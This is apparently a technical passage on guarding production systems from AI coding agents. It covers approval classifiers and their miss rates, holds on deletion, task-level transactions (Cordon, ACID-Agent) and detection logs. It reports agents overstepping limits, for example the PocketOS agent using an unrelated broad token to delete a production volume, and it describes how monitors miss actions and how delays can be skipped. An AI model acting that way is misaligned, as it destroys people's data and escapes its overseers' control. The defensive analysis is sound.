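Earlier that evening he had caught a mistake when a list of a hundred new resources alarmed him, and he stopped the agent. That time he had seen a list of effects, but for the deletion he relied on a command and a reason. One evening proves little, but it suggests that a pause and a list of the resources to delete would have saved the production database, because he would have seen it on the list and nobody meant to remove it.

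*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, an approval system that runs each shell command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records which files the command changed and which network connections it attempted. A language model then compares this record with the user's request. If the model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise, Caper restores the earlier copy and gives the agent the reason.

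The researchers wrote 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a protected file. They paired each task with a safe version that had the same request and command but a harmless tool, so an approver that reads only the command cannot distinguish the two. They varied what the approving model received.

| Information the approver received | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
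|---|---|---|
| No approver | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| Request, dialogue and command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus effects predicted by a model | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same, plus observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without observed effects, the approver prevented harm mainly by treating every command as suspect, and it blocked most of the safe ones. Someone working to a deadline would soon switch off such a control. With observed effects, the approver could be permissive and still fairly safe.

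In one case Wu and colleagues describe, a user asked the agent to run a database migration with `make migrate`, which runs a program that also drops three tables. Claude Code's own approval system allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command because this indicated data loss with no backup. The agent then copied the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

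The shrinking file was a lucky clue, because dropping a small table from a large production database might not change the file size at all. An approver would need a list of tables and row counts. The method also works only if a rollback can undo every effect. Caper can restore files inside its container, but it cannot recall a request sent to a cloud provider, so it disconnects the container from the network. It therefore could not have tried out `terraform destroy` on Grigorev's account.

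For changes to cloud resources, reviewers can examine a Terraform plan. Terraform calculates the plan from its record of resources, so it is more reliable than a model's guess about what a command will do. But for a database, the plan describes the server and not the data stored on it. Before approving a deletion, a reviewer should also know which account it affects, when an application last wrote to the database, and which backups would survive.

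The agent that proposed the command also should not review it. In the same tests, the YoloFS system showed the agent a summary of its file changes after each command and let it undo them. The agent undid changes in 66 of 102 dangerous runs. Of the 36 runs where it undid nothing, 33 ended in harm. An organisation that relies on detection and recovery has the same reason not to leave detection to the agent.

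### How often people catch a dangerous command

Even well-informed reviewers make mistakes, so human approval is best treated as a filter with an error rate. Claude Code has traditionally prompted users for approval before each command or file change. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a 2026 engineering article, reports that users approve 93% of these prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the figure at 97%.

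Users approved 97% of prompts, which is not in itself careless because most commands an agent proposes are harmless. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks, which suggests that they read plans more closely than individual commands. They may have rejected some plans because they disliked the approach, so the rejection rate doesn't measure how much danger they catch.

Measuring the error rate requires commands that are known to be dangerous. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they knew only as a coding study. Once in each session, the prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline known as approval fatigue.

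At that rate, human approval reduces the number of dangerous commands that run by about a seventh. Engineers working on live systems are probably more careful than the testers, who worked in an environment built for the study and had nothing of their own to lose. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that prompts work badly, since it was replacing them. Still, the decline over a session is a practical reason to ask people for fewer approvals, since an engineer who sees two deletion plans a week can read both.

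Frequent prompts also lead people to turn approval off. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks, as Grigorev's did. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python or Node program, which in practice permits almost any action.

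### Models as approvers

Anthropic's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a second language model, called the classifier, which approves or blocks the agent's actions. Actions that only read files, and edits inside the project, go ahead without a check. Shell commands, web requests and calls to external tools go to the classifier. It first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it examines the same information again with more reasoning, which clears many false alarms.

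The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations. Anthropic removes these so that they cannot sway the classifier toward a bad decision. Such an explanation helped persuade Grigorev to let the deletion run. Anthropic also withholds the output of earlier commands because it might contain instructions planted by an attacker. As a result, the classifier lacks evidence about the target. In Grigorev's case, it could have read the command `terraform destroy`, but not the plan that Terraform printed.

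In its first published tests, Anthropic ran the classifier on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the overreaching ones. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The quick first check alone missed 6.6% but wrongly blocked 8.5%, so adding the second check made auto mode less annoying but let more overreaching actions through.

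In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it treated a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the repository's history, which the request did not mention. Grigorev's request to delete the duplicates could have misled a classifier in the same way. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested auto mode on requests with unclear targets or scope.

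Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%, of the commands that Anthropic's 1,053 testers saw. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the catch rate to just 89.6%. A tired human therefore adds almost nothing to the classifier. The 11% miss rate is not directly comparable with the earlier 17%, because these commands were clearly dangerous, while the 52 real cases often looked like reasonable work.

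Auto mode does much worse when the harm is hidden in a program that the command runs. Wu and colleagues found that 62.7% of their dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode, compared with 6.9% when they replaced its classifier with Caper inside Claude Code. They used other companies' models for both the agent and the approver, so the result concerns the information that auto mode's design provides, not the quality of Anthropic's models.

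When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode escalates to a human. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the process. This is a sensible default for an agent with access to production, although it may leave a change half finished.

In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for several subscription plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, while sessions started by scripts still begin with manual approval. Anthropic nevertheless advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. A miss rate of 11% or 17% is tolerable when a mistake means redoing an hour's work, but not when it could destroy the only copy of a customer database.

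### Evidence from change advisory boards

Companies tried stricter human approval long before agents existed, with mixed results at best. The best-known evidence comes from DevOps Research and Assessment (DORA), a research programme that surveys people who build and run software. Its *2019 Accelerate State of DevOps Report* (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of work and data from more than 31,000 professionals.

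DORA (2019) compared organisations that required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes with those that did not. Respondents whose organisations required this approval were 2.6 times more likely to be in the group with the lowest software delivery performance. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower share of failed changes. The data also supported the explanation that approval might do harm by slowing releases, which leads teams to bundle more changes into each one and so makes releases riskier.

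These survey answers show association rather than cause. A company with fragile systems may introduce a board because its changes keep failing. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) instead analysed records of more than a million production changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. Advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and at some firms the board rejected none all year. About 3.8% of major changes led to an incident, compared with 1.6% of all changes.

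Major changes are more complex to begin with, so the higher incident rate does not prove that the boards were useless. Staff may also withdraw or repair weak proposals before a board meets, so a high approval rate can hide some benefit. The FCA found that firms with longer-established governance had fewer incidents per change. But a board that never refuses a change resembles a user who approves 97% of prompts, and the existence of an approval step is poor evidence that it stops anything.

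DORA instead recommends peer review by a colleague on the same team, together with automated tests. Its current guidance on streamlining change approval argues that people far removed from a change may not understand its implications, and recommends flagging high-risk changes early for additional scrutiny. For agents, this favours sending a deletion plan to an engineer who knows the database over sending every change to a committee.

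All of this evidence concerns changes made by people, who propose far fewer changes than an agent can. Smaller batches may still be safer, because a reviewer can follow a plan with three changes more easily than one with a hundred.

### The dispute over Amazon's Kiro

In early 2026 the Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services. According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, the newspaper cited four unnamed people and described a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025. It reported that engineers let Kiro make changes, and that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create" the environment it was working on. A source quoted in PC Gamer's *Reports claim an AWS outage last year was caused by an AI* said that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that there had been at least two such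 outages.

Amazon published a rebuttal confirming a disruption in December but attributing it to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured access. The disruption affected one service, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon received no customer inquiries about it. The company called the claim of a second event affecting AWS entirely false. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation before any action by default, and that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

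The two accounts differ more over blame than over how the outage happened. An outage can depend both on an agent choosing a destructive repair and on the agent having a role that is too broad. Amazon fairly points out that a person or an ordinary tool with the same role could have caused the same outage. But its statement omits which commands ran and whether anyone approved them, and Amazon has not released its internal report. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a reviewer approved the deletion or never saw it.

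A similar dispute followed in March. Nolan (2026) reports in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* that an internal Amazon document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents. According to CNBC, the reference disappeared before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

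After the December disruption, Amazon added safeguards that include "mandatory peer review for production access". This could mean that a colleague approves each production change, or only that a colleague approves giving someone access. Reviewing only access would address the overly broad role, but once an engineer had access, an agent could still delete the environment without anyone else reading the command.

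## Delaying a command's effect

Some systems accept a delete command and report success, but keep the data for a while so that someone can cancel the deletion. The agent continues its task, and nobody has to review the command beforehand. Instead, someone has to notice a bad deletion before the delay ends. Delays range from seconds in a database transaction to a month for an encryption key, and many destructive commands have no delay.

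### Database transactions

The changes in a database transaction become permanent when the client sends `COMMIT`, and until then `ROLLBACK` undoes them. Most developers use transactions for changes to rows, but in PostgreSQL they also cover most changes to the structure of a database, such as this one:

```sql
BEGIN;
DROP TABLE shop.orders;
ROLLBACK;
```

PostgreSQL does not erase a table's files until the transaction commits, so the rollback restores the table with all its rows. In MySQL, the same three lines destroy the table. MySQL commits any open transaction before it runs `DROP TABLE`, which also makes earlier changes in that transaction permanent. The `ROLLBACK` then succeeds because it has nothing left to undo, and an agent that reads only this reply could report that the table is safe. `TRUNCATE` behaves like `DROP TABLE` in each system. MySQL 8.0 introduced what its developers call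 atomic structural changes, which prevent a crash such as a power failure from leaving a table half dropped, but the user still cannot roll the command back.

In PostgreSQL, a statement sent outside an explicit transaction commits as soon as it finishes. A command filter that counts affected rows before committing therefore has to open the transaction itself and refuse any `COMMIT` from the agent. On MySQL, it would also have to refuse structural changes, since each one acts as a commit.

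These holds have to be short. Once a PostgreSQL transaction has dropped a table, every application that tries to read the table waits until the transaction ends. A filter can hold the transaction open for a second while it counts rows, but not overnight while it waits for an engineer.

### Staged changes and soft deletion

Railway, the hosting company in the PocketOS incident, offers two longer delays. The first, staged changes, works much like a saved Terraform plan. Railway's dashboard collects changes, such as adding a service or removing a database, and shows how they differ from the current setup. As Abdelwahab explains, nothing takes effect until the user deploys the whole set, and the user can discard individual changes first. The second is soft deletion, in which a system marks something as deleted and erases it only when the hold window ends.

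A staged deletion takes effect only if someone deploys it, while a soft-deleted volume is permanently deleted unless someone intervenes. Soft deletion therefore doesn't interrupt anyone, but it saves the data only if someone notices the deletion in time.

Applications can implement soft deletion for individual rows, such as the orders agent's `void` status, which has a hold window of one week. Soft deletion doesn't preserve overwritten values. If the agent sets every order's address to the same street, the old addresses are gone at commit, and few databases offer a hold period for overwritten data.

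ClickHouse, an analytics database, keeps a dropped table's data for 480 seconds by default, during which `UNDROP TABLE` can restore it. An administrator can lengthen this period in the server's configuration, which an agent with only a database login cannot edit. The delay does not protect rows removed with `TRUNCATE` or `DELETE`, and an agent can bypass it by adding `SYNC` to `DROP TABLE`, which makes the server erase the data immediately. If an agent tries to repair its mistake by creating an empty table under the old name, `UNDROP TABLE` fails until someone frees that name.

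Encryption keys get the longest holds because deleting a key makes everything encrypted with it unreadable, including any backups that use the same key. AWS does not allow immediate deletion of the keys it generates in its Key Management Service. According to its documentation, the waiting period is 7 to 30 days, with 30 as the default, and an authorised user can cancel the deletion during that time. An agent could request 7 days instead of 30, but an administrator can write a policy that rejects short waiting periods.

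During the wait, AWS blocks use of the key. Applications that need it start to fail, which alerts people while they can still cancel the deletion. Some applications keep working, though. For example, a virtual server with an encrypted disk already attached keeps a usable copy of the disk's own key in memory, so it fails only when someone next attaches the disk. If the server runs for a month without a restart, the deletion could become final before anyone learns of it.

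Secrets Manager, AWS's store for passwords and tokens, similarly waits 7 to 30 days before deleting a secret. But its delete command accepts the flag `--force-delete-without-recovery`, which skips the wait, and an agent that has seen this flag in an example may well include it. A delay that the agent can skip in the same command gives about as much protection as a confirmation prompt that it can answer itself, so an administrator should block the flag and ClickHouse's `SYNC` wherever the agent's access passes through a filter.

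### How long a hold has to last

A hold works only if this condition is met:

**hold window > detection time + time to decide and cancel**

The last term includes finding somebody with permission to cancel, convincing them that the deletion was a mistake, and carrying out the cancellation. On AWS, for instance, a key stays disabled after someone cancels its deletion, until an administrator enables it again.

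If an agent deletes a volume at 18:00 on Friday and an employee notices that it is missing at 09:00 on Monday, the volume has been gone for 63 hours.

| Hold window | Hold ends | Time left on Monday at 09:00 |
|---|---|---|
| 480 seconds (ClickHouse's default) | Friday 18:08 | None |
| 48 hours (Railway's volumes) | Sunday 18:00 | None, 15 hours too late |
| 72 hours | Monday 18:00 | 9 hours |
| 7 days (AWS's minimum for keys) | Friday 18:00 | 4 days and 9 hours |

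If the Monday is a public holiday, the employee arrives after 87 hours and the 72-hour hold is also too short. An organisation should therefore make the window longer than the slowest detection it can plausibly expect. Most deletions of busy systems are noticed within minutes, so an average would hide the few that take days.

The organisation can also shorten the detection time. If an alarm reaches an engineer on Friday at 18:05, five minutes after the deletion, a 48-hour delay is plenty. An eight-minute delay is barely enough, because it leaves the engineer three minutes to open a laptop and work out what happened. ClickHouse's eight-minute default suits someone who realises the mistake while still at the keyboard. It could also suit a program that checks every drop and runs `UNDROP TABLE` automatically.

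Longer holds increase storage costs and delay deletions that people want, such as the removal of a former customer's personal data. Both drawbacks are modest for most production databases. A more common problem is that the hold covers one route to the data but not another.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. It kept its production database on a Railway volume, a disk that Railway manages for the customer. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave his side in a post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and Abdelwahab gave Railway's side a few days later.

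The deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Jacobs (2026), in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, embeds Crane's post, dated 25 April, which places the event "yesterday afternoon". The AI Incident Database also gives 24 April. Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) gives "Friday, April 25", but 25 April was a Saturday.

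Crane was using Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 for a routine job in the staging environment. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume. To do this, it used the account-wide token, which it found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token only to add and remove custom domains.

The agent then sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's identifier. Railway's programming interface (API) handled it like a request from any deployment script and carried it out at once. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. If he had deleted the volume in Railway's dashboard, he would have had 48 hours to undo the deletion.

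When he asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's account of its own earlier action is weak evidence about the cause, but this mistake is at least plausible. The request identified the volume by a string of letters and digits and did not name an environment, so anyone reading the command would have had to look up the volume to find out which environments used it.

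Within ten minutes Crane had publicly alerted Railway's chief executive. More than 30 hours later, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored the newest backup it could find, which was three months old. On Saturday morning people arrived to collect cars, and the rental companies had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping his customers rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe kept billing them.

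Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's 27 April message announcing that Railway had recovered the data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the recovery time as two days.

Crane and Abdelwahab agree about the request and the missing delay, but describe Railway's part differently.

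| Subject | Crane | Abdelwahab, for Railway |
|---|---|---|
| Backups | They were on the same volume and went with it | A cascading delete made them look unavailable |
| Tokens | Every token had full power over the account | Narrower tokens existed, but the choice was not obvious |
| Remedy | A confirmation that an agent cannot complete | A 48-hour hold on deletions through the API |

Crane quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that "wiping a volume deletes all backups". Abdelwahab's wording suggests that the request removed the backups from view without destroying every copy. He adds that Railway keeps separate off-site "disaster backups" for all customers, including those who set up none of their own. He does not explicitly say that the recovered data came from these backups, though Good Morning America presents the passage as Railway's explanation of the recovery.

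Crane's practical complaint holds either way. PocketOS could not see or restore any recent copy itself, and Railway had not promised when it would restore one. Alexey Grigorev was in the same position two months earlier, when AWS found a snapshot of his course database that he had not known about. Both recoveries were lucky, and neither customer could have planned on them.

The disagreement over tokens is partly about what "scoped" means. Abdelwahab lists tokens for an account, a workspace and a single project, and a customer can narrow a project token to one environment. These scopes limit where a token works. Crane also wanted limits on what a token can do, so that one for managing domains cannot delete a volume. A token confined to production would still have allowed this deletion if the domains belonged to the production service. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, which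 lets outside applications act on a customer's behalf.

Railway has since extended the 48-hour hold on dashboard deletions to deletions through the API, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. The backup delay matters as much as the API hold, because cancelling a volume's deletion is less useful if the system has already deleted the backups an engineer needs to undo damage from the day before.

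Crane asked for a confirmation step instead, such as typing the volume's name or answering a text message. A confirmation step prevents the outage, which a hold may not. But it would also interrupt every deployment script that deletes temporary volumes, and Abdelwahab stresses that such scripts rely on requests running as soon as Railway has authenticated them. A hold doesn't require their owners to change anything, which is probably the best argument for using holds in programming interfaces, where nobody is available to confirm a request.

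The new hold would very likely have saved PocketOS, because Crane raised the alarm within ten minutes and would have had almost two days left to cancel. But this deletion was easy to notice, since he was already paying attention to the system and car rental companies would soon have complained. If a database that nobody used until Monday were deleted on Friday afternoon, the deletion would become final on Sunday, probably before anyone noticed. Like deletion protection on a managed database, the hold does not cover the tables inside the volume.

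### Holding back a whole task

Holds on individual resources don't fully protect a task that touches files, a database and outside services, because cancelling one deletion does not undo the agent's other actions. Several research groups have proposed treating the agent's whole task as one transaction. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, June 2026) presents a prototype that sits between an agent and its tools.

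When the agent writes or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a shadow state, a private version of the workspace. The agent's later commands run against that version, so the agent can test its changes while the real files stay as they were. Cordon holds messages, web requests and other actions on the outside world in an outbox. It also records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one. If the agent reads a log file, summarises it and puts the summary in a message, the record links the file, the summary and the message.

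At the end, a validator examines the file changes, the waiting actions and the links between them. If they pass, Cordon applies the changes to the real workspace and releases the outbox. If not, it discards both. The researchers write the condition for a commit like this:

`commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)`

*C* stands for the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. A task *T* may commit only if it satisfies *C*, all the outside actions in its set *E* are still waiting, and Cordon can still reverse its writes *W* and deletions *D*.

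External actions are harder to handle than file changes because nobody can recall a message once it is sent. If Cordon crashes just after sending a message, it resends it only if there is evidence that the first attempt failed. If a crash interrupts a command, Cordon flags the command for manual review because it cannot determine how much of it ran.

An agent that repairs infrastructure often needs the reply to one request before it can write the next, but a request waiting in the outbox has no reply yet. Cordon therefore suits work that mostly happens in files and ends with a few messages. For an agent that creates a server, reads its address and then configures it, somebody would need to build a simulated reply or let some requests through early.

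### Why a checker needs the history

Chen and colleagues support the design with an argument about the information available to any checker. A task's history, *H*, is everything that has happened in it, but a checker receives only part of that history, π(*H*). A command filter receives the text of one statement, and an output scanner receives one outgoing message. If *H* breaks a rule, another history *H′* does not, and π(*H*) = π(*H′*), the checker has no basis for treating them differently, so it either blocks the legitimate one or allows the harmful one.

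The same SQL statement can delete old orders from staging or from production. A better model or a longer list of patterns doesn't help distinguish the two cases, because the information needed to do so is not in the input. Wu and colleagues built their tests of Caper from pairs like this.

The argument is sound, but it supports delay only indirectly. Waiting helps because, by the end of a task, a checker has more of the history and can inspect effects it would otherwise have to predict. But it could get some of this information without waiting, for example by looking up which environment a volume belongs to.

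Cordon also receives only part of the history. It records a version of what the user wants, and if two users type the same request but mean different databases, its validator cannot distinguish their tasks. In the PocketOS case, the validator would have needed information showing that the identifier in the request belonged to production. Cordon might have stopped that request anyway, because it blocks network access for shell commands by default. If an administrator had added Railway to the permitted hosts, the result would have depended on how Cordon classified the request.

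### Cordon's results

To test Cordon, Chen and colleagues built 45 harmful workflows by combining nine types of existing defence with five types of risk: changes to sensitive files, the same changes made through a command, two ways of leaking secrets, and mass deletion. With no protection, the agent caused harm in all 45. Cordon stopped all 45 before they took effect. Adapted versions of existing defences stopped 14, missed 26 and detected the other 5 only after the harm was done.

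In one of the deletion cases, the agent ran a cleanup command inside a folder where it had permission to work, so a sandbox (an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach) would not have blocked it. Cordon collected the deletions in its shadow state, counted them, and discarded them all because the number exceeded a limit in the policy. This catches a cleanup that deletes far too many files, but not the deletion of one small, irreplaceable file, which would stay under the limit.

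The perfect score deserves some caution. The same researchers designed the system, wrote the workflows and adapted the competing defences. They chose risks that become visible only across several steps, which their design should handle well. The figure of 14 comes from testing separate kinds of defence on separate cases, so it does not measure how a company running several of them together would fare. In addition, only a fifth of the design concerns deletion.

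There is less evidence on how often Cordon would block legitimate work. Agents did about as well with it as without it on subsets of two standard sets of harmless tasks, scoring 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on τ-bench, and 100% both ways on Terminal-Bench. Unlike Wu and colleagues' tasks, these were not paired with the dangerous ones. A safe mass deletion that the user had asked for would have been a more demanding test.

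In 15 trials where an agent's step failed, Cordon discarded the changes in a median of about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue correctly every time. Developers often use Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, to undo an agent's mistakes. Git's restore command left a median of 73 differences, largely because it ignores files that it does not track, and the task could not continue correctly in any trial. Adding a cleanup command raised the successes to 12 of 15. The other three failures came from changed file permissions, which Git does not fully record.

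Cordon can cancel a command quickly because it copies the workspace before running it, but copying a large workspace slows down every command. When a person had to approve each risky step, the average task took 31 seconds instead of 26. Cordon's protection covers only tools that pass through it and whose effects it can observe. It either blocks an unsupported tool or records that it cannot reverse what the tool did, and such a record would not restore a production database on another company's servers.

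### Checking each step instead

In *Agentic Transaction* (August 2026), Sun, Wang and Li proposed giving agents the four properties that database designers call ACID. Atomicity means that a transaction happens completely or not at all, and consistency means that it leaves the data in a valid state. Isolation keeps simultaneous transactions from interfering with each other, and durability preserves committed results through a crash. The proposal redefines each property for agents, which may take a different path every time they attempt a task. It requires the result to satisfy the task's conditions, whatever path the agent takes.

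ACID-Agent commits more often than Cordon. It divides a task into units. In each unit, the agent explores the data, runs code and submits the result for validation. A failed unit leaves no changes in the workspace or the agent's memory, and the agent retries it up to twice.

Cordon's validation checks for forbidden effects, while ACID-Agent's checks for unsupported decisions. A small language model estimates how probable the agent's code is with and without the evidence from exploration. If the evidence makes little difference, the agent probably did not base its decision on what it found, and the system triggers a retry. Execution errors and criticism from a language model can also trigger one.

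Sun and colleagues tested this on KramaBench, a set of 104 data analysis tasks. With the model Qwen3.5, ACID-Agent scored 74.6% and Claude Code 64.0%. With the stronger GLM-5.2, the scores were closer, at 77.4% and 74.2%. On one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could remain in the workspace and the agent's memory. Similarly, an agent whose deletion is cancelled may run the same command again if its context still contains the mistaken reasoning, so restarting it from a clean context is safer.

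None of these tasks involved destructive commands, so the scores don't measure how well data loss is prevented. Checking decisions against evidence is still relevant because the PocketOS agent, by its own account, guessed which environment the volume belonged to and never checked. A validator of this kind might have caught the guess, but only if it had run before the agent sent the request.

Sun and colleagues propose rolling back an invalid effect or, where that is impossible, compensating for it with a second action. A company can refund a payment or correct a message, but no later action can compensate for deleting the only copy of a database. A task-level transaction therefore has to either hold the deletion until after validation or first make a copy that the agent cannot reach.

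## Logs, alarms and state comparison

A hold window or a backup helps only if someone finds out that a command did harm. They can find out from the database's log of statements, from the cloud provider's log of requests, or by comparing the data before and after the command. Each method misses some kinds of damage, often because of a default setting.

### The database's statement log

PostgreSQL can log the SQL statements it receives, but an administrator has to turn this on. The `log_statement` setting has four levels, according to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for PostgreSQL settings.

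| Level | What the server logs |
|---|---|
| `none` | No statements |
| `ddl` | Changes to structure, such as `CREATE`, `ALTER` and `DROP` |
| `mod` | The same, plus `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE`, `TRUNCATE` and `COPY FROM` |
| `all` | Every statement, except those with simple syntax errors |

PostgreSQL's `log_statement` setting defaults to `none`, and Microsoft keeps that default in its Azure PostgreSQL service. PostgreSQL does log errors together with the statements that caused them. With default settings, the log therefore records a `DROP TABLE` that the server refused but not one that succeeded.

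Tenable's *3.1.25 Ensure 'log_statement' is set correctly*, a security check for PostgreSQL, recommends `ddl` unless an organisation's own policy differs. With `ddl`, the server logs `DROP TABLE shop.orders` but not `DELETE FROM shop.orders`. An agent that cannot drop a table may delete its rows instead, so a company with tight permissions and `ddl` logging could lose a table's contents without a log entry.

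The `mod` level has a smaller gap. CYBERTEC, a PostgreSQL consultancy, warns that `mod` does not log every data modification. PostgreSQL classifies a statement by its outermost command, so it treats `SELECT close_old_orders()` as a read and does not log it, even if the function deletes rows.

Even at `all`, the standard log records only what was requested. Tantor Labs' *F.29. pgAudit* explains that pgAudit, a PostgreSQL extension, records what happened while the database carried out the request. If a script assembles a table's name from two pieces of text and then drops the table, the standard log contains only the script, so a search for the table's name finds nothing. pgAudit logs the resulting `DROP TABLE` with the full name. But according to Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit*, a pgAudit record includes a statement's parameters only if someone has turned that option on.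 Otherwise, an investigator may find `UPDATE products SET price = $1 WHERE id = $2` without either number.

None of these logs holds the values that a command overwrote. A guide on Tessl suggests capturing them with either a trigger, which is a small program that the database runs on each change, or logical replication, which streams changes to another system. A trigger can copy the old and new versions of each row into an audit table, but it won't save rows that `TRUNCATE` removes, because `TRUNCATE` does not run row triggers. Logical replication normally sends only the key of an old row, so an administrator has to configure each table that matters to send the full old row.

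PostgreSQL writes a log entry as soon as it receives a statement. Most of the delay comes from the collector, the program that copies entries to a monitoring system on another machine. Copying can take anywhere from less than a second to several minutes.

### The cloud provider's API log

Deleting a whole database server involves no SQL, so it never appears in a statement log. The provider's log of API requests, CloudTrail on AWS, does record it. Each entry contains the request, its time, the identity that sent it, its parameters and any error. A `terraform destroy` produces a separate entry for each resource it deletes, and the entry for a database shows whether the request specified a final snapshot.

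AWS CloudTrail keeps 90 days of log entries without any setup, but only for requests that manage resources. By default, it does not log operations on the data inside those resources, such as deleting a single file from cloud storage. An agent that deletes backup files one at a time would leave no entry in CloudTrail unless someone had already turned on logging for data operations. CloudTrail typically delivers its log files about five minutes after a request, but AWS does not guarantee that time.

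### Comparing the state before and after

State comparison involves recording some facts about the data and checking them again later. It finds a change whichever command, tool or account made it, including one made by a function that the statement log missed. The simplest comparison lists the tables and counts their rows. A stricter one also calculates a checksum, a short value that changes if any part of the data does. For the online shop's `orders` table, a nightly job could run this query:

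```sql
SELECT count(*) AS orders,
       sum(total) AS revenue,
       md5(string_agg(o::text, '' ORDER BY id)) AS checksum
FROM shop.orders o
WHERE created_at < '2026-09-01';
```

If the shop never alters orders from before September, all three results should stay the same from one night to the next.

| Damage to the old orders | Count | Revenue | Checksum |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent deletes 200 of them | Changes | Changes | Changes |
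| An agent sets every total to zero | Same | Changes | Changes |
| An agent gives every order the same address | Same | Same | Changes |

Current orders change all day, so a changed checksum isn't by itself evidence of a mistake. A program can instead list the rows that changed during an agent's task and compare them with what the person requested. If the task was to correct one address and 4,000 rows changed, something has gone wrong.

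State comparison does not show who made a change, which is a reason to keep the logs as well. It also finds changes only when it runs, so a nightly job can take a day to find a deletion. Running it at the end of each task shortens the delay, but it must then allow for changes that customers made in the meantime.

### The parts of detection time

Detection time is the total time it takes for the system to record an event, a collector to deliver the record, a rule to fire, and someone able to act to see the alarm. If an agent running a faulty cleanup on production issues one statement every two seconds, it issues 30 more statements for each minute that detection takes.

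| Step | Time it takes | Time since the first statement | Statements so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The server logs the statement | Under a second | 0 minutes | 1 |
| The collector delivers the entry | 1 minute | 1 minute | 30 |
| The rule, which runs every four minutes, fires | Up to 4 minutes | 5 minutes | 150 |
| An engineer opens the alarm | 10 minutes | 15 minutes | 450 |

The agent can therefore run 150 statements before a "five-minute alarm" goes off, and 450 before anyone sees it. Running the rule every ten seconds would save almost four minutes, whereas a faster collector could save at most one. The engineer's response adds the most delay. If the alarm starts a program that revokes the agent's grants, the agent stops after 150 statements, or about 35 if the rule runs every ten seconds. A false alarm would then interrupt a legitimate task, but an administrator can restore the grants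 in a minute.

An alarm cannot limit the damage from a single command. The PocketOS agent deleted a production volume in nine seconds, so even the fastest of these alarms could only have let recovery start sooner.

### Row counts, marker rows and configuration drift

PostgreSQL counts the rows inserted, updated and deleted in each table, and a monitoring program can read these counts without scanning the data. A rule might raise an alarm when commands delete more than 1,000 rows from a table within a minute. Updates need their own rule, because an `UPDATE` of every row leaves the number of rows unchanged. `TRUNCATE` does not raise the deletion count, so the program should also watch the database's estimate of how many rows remain.

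Thresholds are hard to choose. If the limit is low, a scheduled archiving job sets off the alarm every night and engineers learn to ignore it. With a limit of 1,000 rows a minute, an agent that deletes ten rows every two seconds never triggers the alarm, even though it deletes 300 rows a minute and 18,000 an hour. A second rule with a daily limit would catch this.

Marker rows avoid the need for a threshold. An administrator adds an invented order for a customer who doesn't exist, and a program checks every ten seconds that the row is still there and unchanged. No ordinary task should touch it, but an `UPDATE` or `DELETE` without a condition always will. To catch narrower commands, the administrator can scatter several markers across different years, countries and order statuses. If a command affects a fraction *f* of the rows, and the *k* markers resemble the real ones, the chance that it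 hits at least one is:

`P = 1 − (1 − f)^k`

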